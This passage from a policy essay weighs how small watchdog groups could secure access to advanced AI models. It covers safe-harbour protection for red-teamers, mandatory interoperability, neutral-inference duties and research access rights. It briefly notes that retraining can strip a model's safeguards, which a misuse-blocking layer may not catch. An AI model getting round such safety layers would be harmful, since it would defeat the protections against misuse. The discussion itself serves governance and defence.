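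The harder problem is who would decide which groups qualify. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) reports experts' worries about private companies controlling access to powerful models. A provider that chooses its own auditors has a conflict of interest, and a government could favour friendly newsrooms. Mozilla recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated programme for researchers. A similar body could also assess watchdogs, but it would need money, staff and a way to verify small groups that lack a registration number.

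### Protection for people who test models

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who test their models in good faith and in the public interest. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against them, and under a technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. The proposal came from researchers who had tested AI systems themselves. They reported that some colleagues feared reprisals for doing or publishing such research, and that companies' own access programmes were underfunded, too narrow in membership and too close to the companies.

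These commitments would settle several questions that usage policies leave open about auditing a provider's model. With a safe harbour, the monitor's owners would not have to ask the provider before testing whether its model writes false voting information more readily for one party than for another.

Attackers could pretend to be researchers, so the protection could cover only testers who follow published rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. The provider could still block a dangerous answer immediately, then restore the account once the tester has shown that they followed the rules. This would take some staff time, but much less than building a new service. It wouldn't help a group that lost access for another reason, such as because a model was retired.

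### Letting others adapt a company's model

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a more ambitious proposal in 2025, in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He wants a law or norm of "mandatory interoperability", under which AI companies would have to let others retrain their models and try to align them differently. Outsiders would be able to change all of a model's weights through an interface, not just rewrite its system prompt, but they would not be able to download the weights.

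Either independent inspectors would check the interface for tampering, or the company would give its weights to several secure third parties that would run the interface themselves. Many organisations could then compete to offer the version that best served users. A nonprofit might train a version to describe AI companies no more favourably than it describes cement companies, and newsrooms could rent it. Greenblatt compares this to telecoms and utilities, where regulators have separated the network from the services that run on it.

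He would keep protections against bioweapons and similar misuse, based on a common standard. Beyond that, companies would sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that gave them substantial control. At a minimum, they would have to be open about how they ban users. This would remove much of the discretion that makes usage policies a problem for watchdogs.

The main security objection is that retraining can remove a model's safeguards, and each extra company holding the weights gives thieves another target. In response, Greenblatt proposes using secure hosts and keeping the layer that blocks misuse separate from the model. He considers this safer than forcing companies to publish the weights of very capable models. But nobody has shown that this separate layer could reliably stop misuse by a model retrained to evade it.

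Greenblatt thinks companies could earn roughly as much as they do now, but the result might be expensive for small customers. If a closed model had a trillion parameters, each fully retrained version would need its own server, which would cost about $193,000 a year at the earlier price of $22 an hour. The lobbying monitor couldn't afford that alone, but a thousand groups sharing one version would each pay about $193 a year.

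A commenter on the proposal objected that retraining rights would not reduce AI companies' profits or their head start with unreleased models. Another replied that competition could lower prices, and that the public could safely use models too dangerous to release as open weights. Greenblatt separately suggests that companies release models more often, which would shorten the head start. He wrote the piece in about an hour and a half and called it a set of quick guesses, so many details remain open. The proposal would help watchdogs more with neutrality than with availability, because a government could order every host to stop at once.

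### Fair terms and a right to study models

Besanson and Celani's *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes "Neutral Inference", a set of duties for AI providers that have become gatekeepers for other businesses. These providers would have to offer similar customers similar terms, resolve disputes quickly and keep records that auditors could check. A follow-up paper with the same title adds that providers would publish their speed, error rates and usage limits. Auditors would send matched requests to check that outside customers got service as good as the provider's own products did. Providers could not punish customers for also using a rival.

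The follow-up also covers models released only to selected partners. The provider would publish its reasons before restricting access, and an audit would check that the partners included everyone with a comparable legitimate need. Such a rule might have let an investigative group's security team argue for early access to Mythos alongside Amazon and Microsoft. It would not give the lobbying monitor the same claim, because reading filings is not security work.

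Opening a partner programme to more organisations could let in an attacker, and audits cost money. To address these concerns, the proposal exempts measures to prevent abuse and applies only to providers that meet the test for gatekeepers. However, a provider could misuse the exemption by describing an unwelcome customer as a risk. American law is another obstacle because, as Besanson and Celani note, US courts are reluctant to force companies to deal with others, especially since the Supreme Court's Trinko decision. The rules are also mainly about competition, so to protect watchdogs, lawmakers would need to add a ban on retaliating against critics.

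A law could give researchers a right to study models, much as Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives them a right to platform data. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* found that lack of access often limits research and that access needs vary greatly between fields. It recommends a special research API. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes a related case for expanding outside safety testers' access.

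Deep access to a model brings security risks. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), produced with the help of 39 experts, matches kinds of access with their risks and suggests ways to reduce them. A bias audit that needs only fixed model versions and a large number of answers is much less risky than an experiment on the weights, so a law could give more people the access such an audit needs. But a right to study a model would not include the right to run a public tool on it. Experience with platform data also suggests that vetting could take months.

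### Which measures to take first

The measures below are ranked roughly by how much they require from providers and lawmakers, starting with those a small group can adopt alone.

| Measure | What it mainly serves | Can a small group adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own test set and saved instructions | Capability and neutrality | Yes |
| 2. Downloaded fallback | Availability | Yes |
| 3. Second provider | Availability | Yes |
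| 4. Protection for good-faith testing | Neutrality | No |
| 5. Better contract terms | Availability | Only by buying with others |
| 6. Verified access for watchdogs | Capability and neutrality | No |
| 7. Right to study models | Neutrality | No |
| 8. Non-discriminatory access | Capability and availability | No |
| 9. Mandatory interoperability | Neutrality | No |

The test set comes first because the other measures depend on it. Without a test set, the monitor's owners could switch to a second provider within minutes and publish worse results for months before anyone noticed. Interoperability comes last because it requires the most from companies and is the least tested, though it could do more for neutrality than any of the measures above it.
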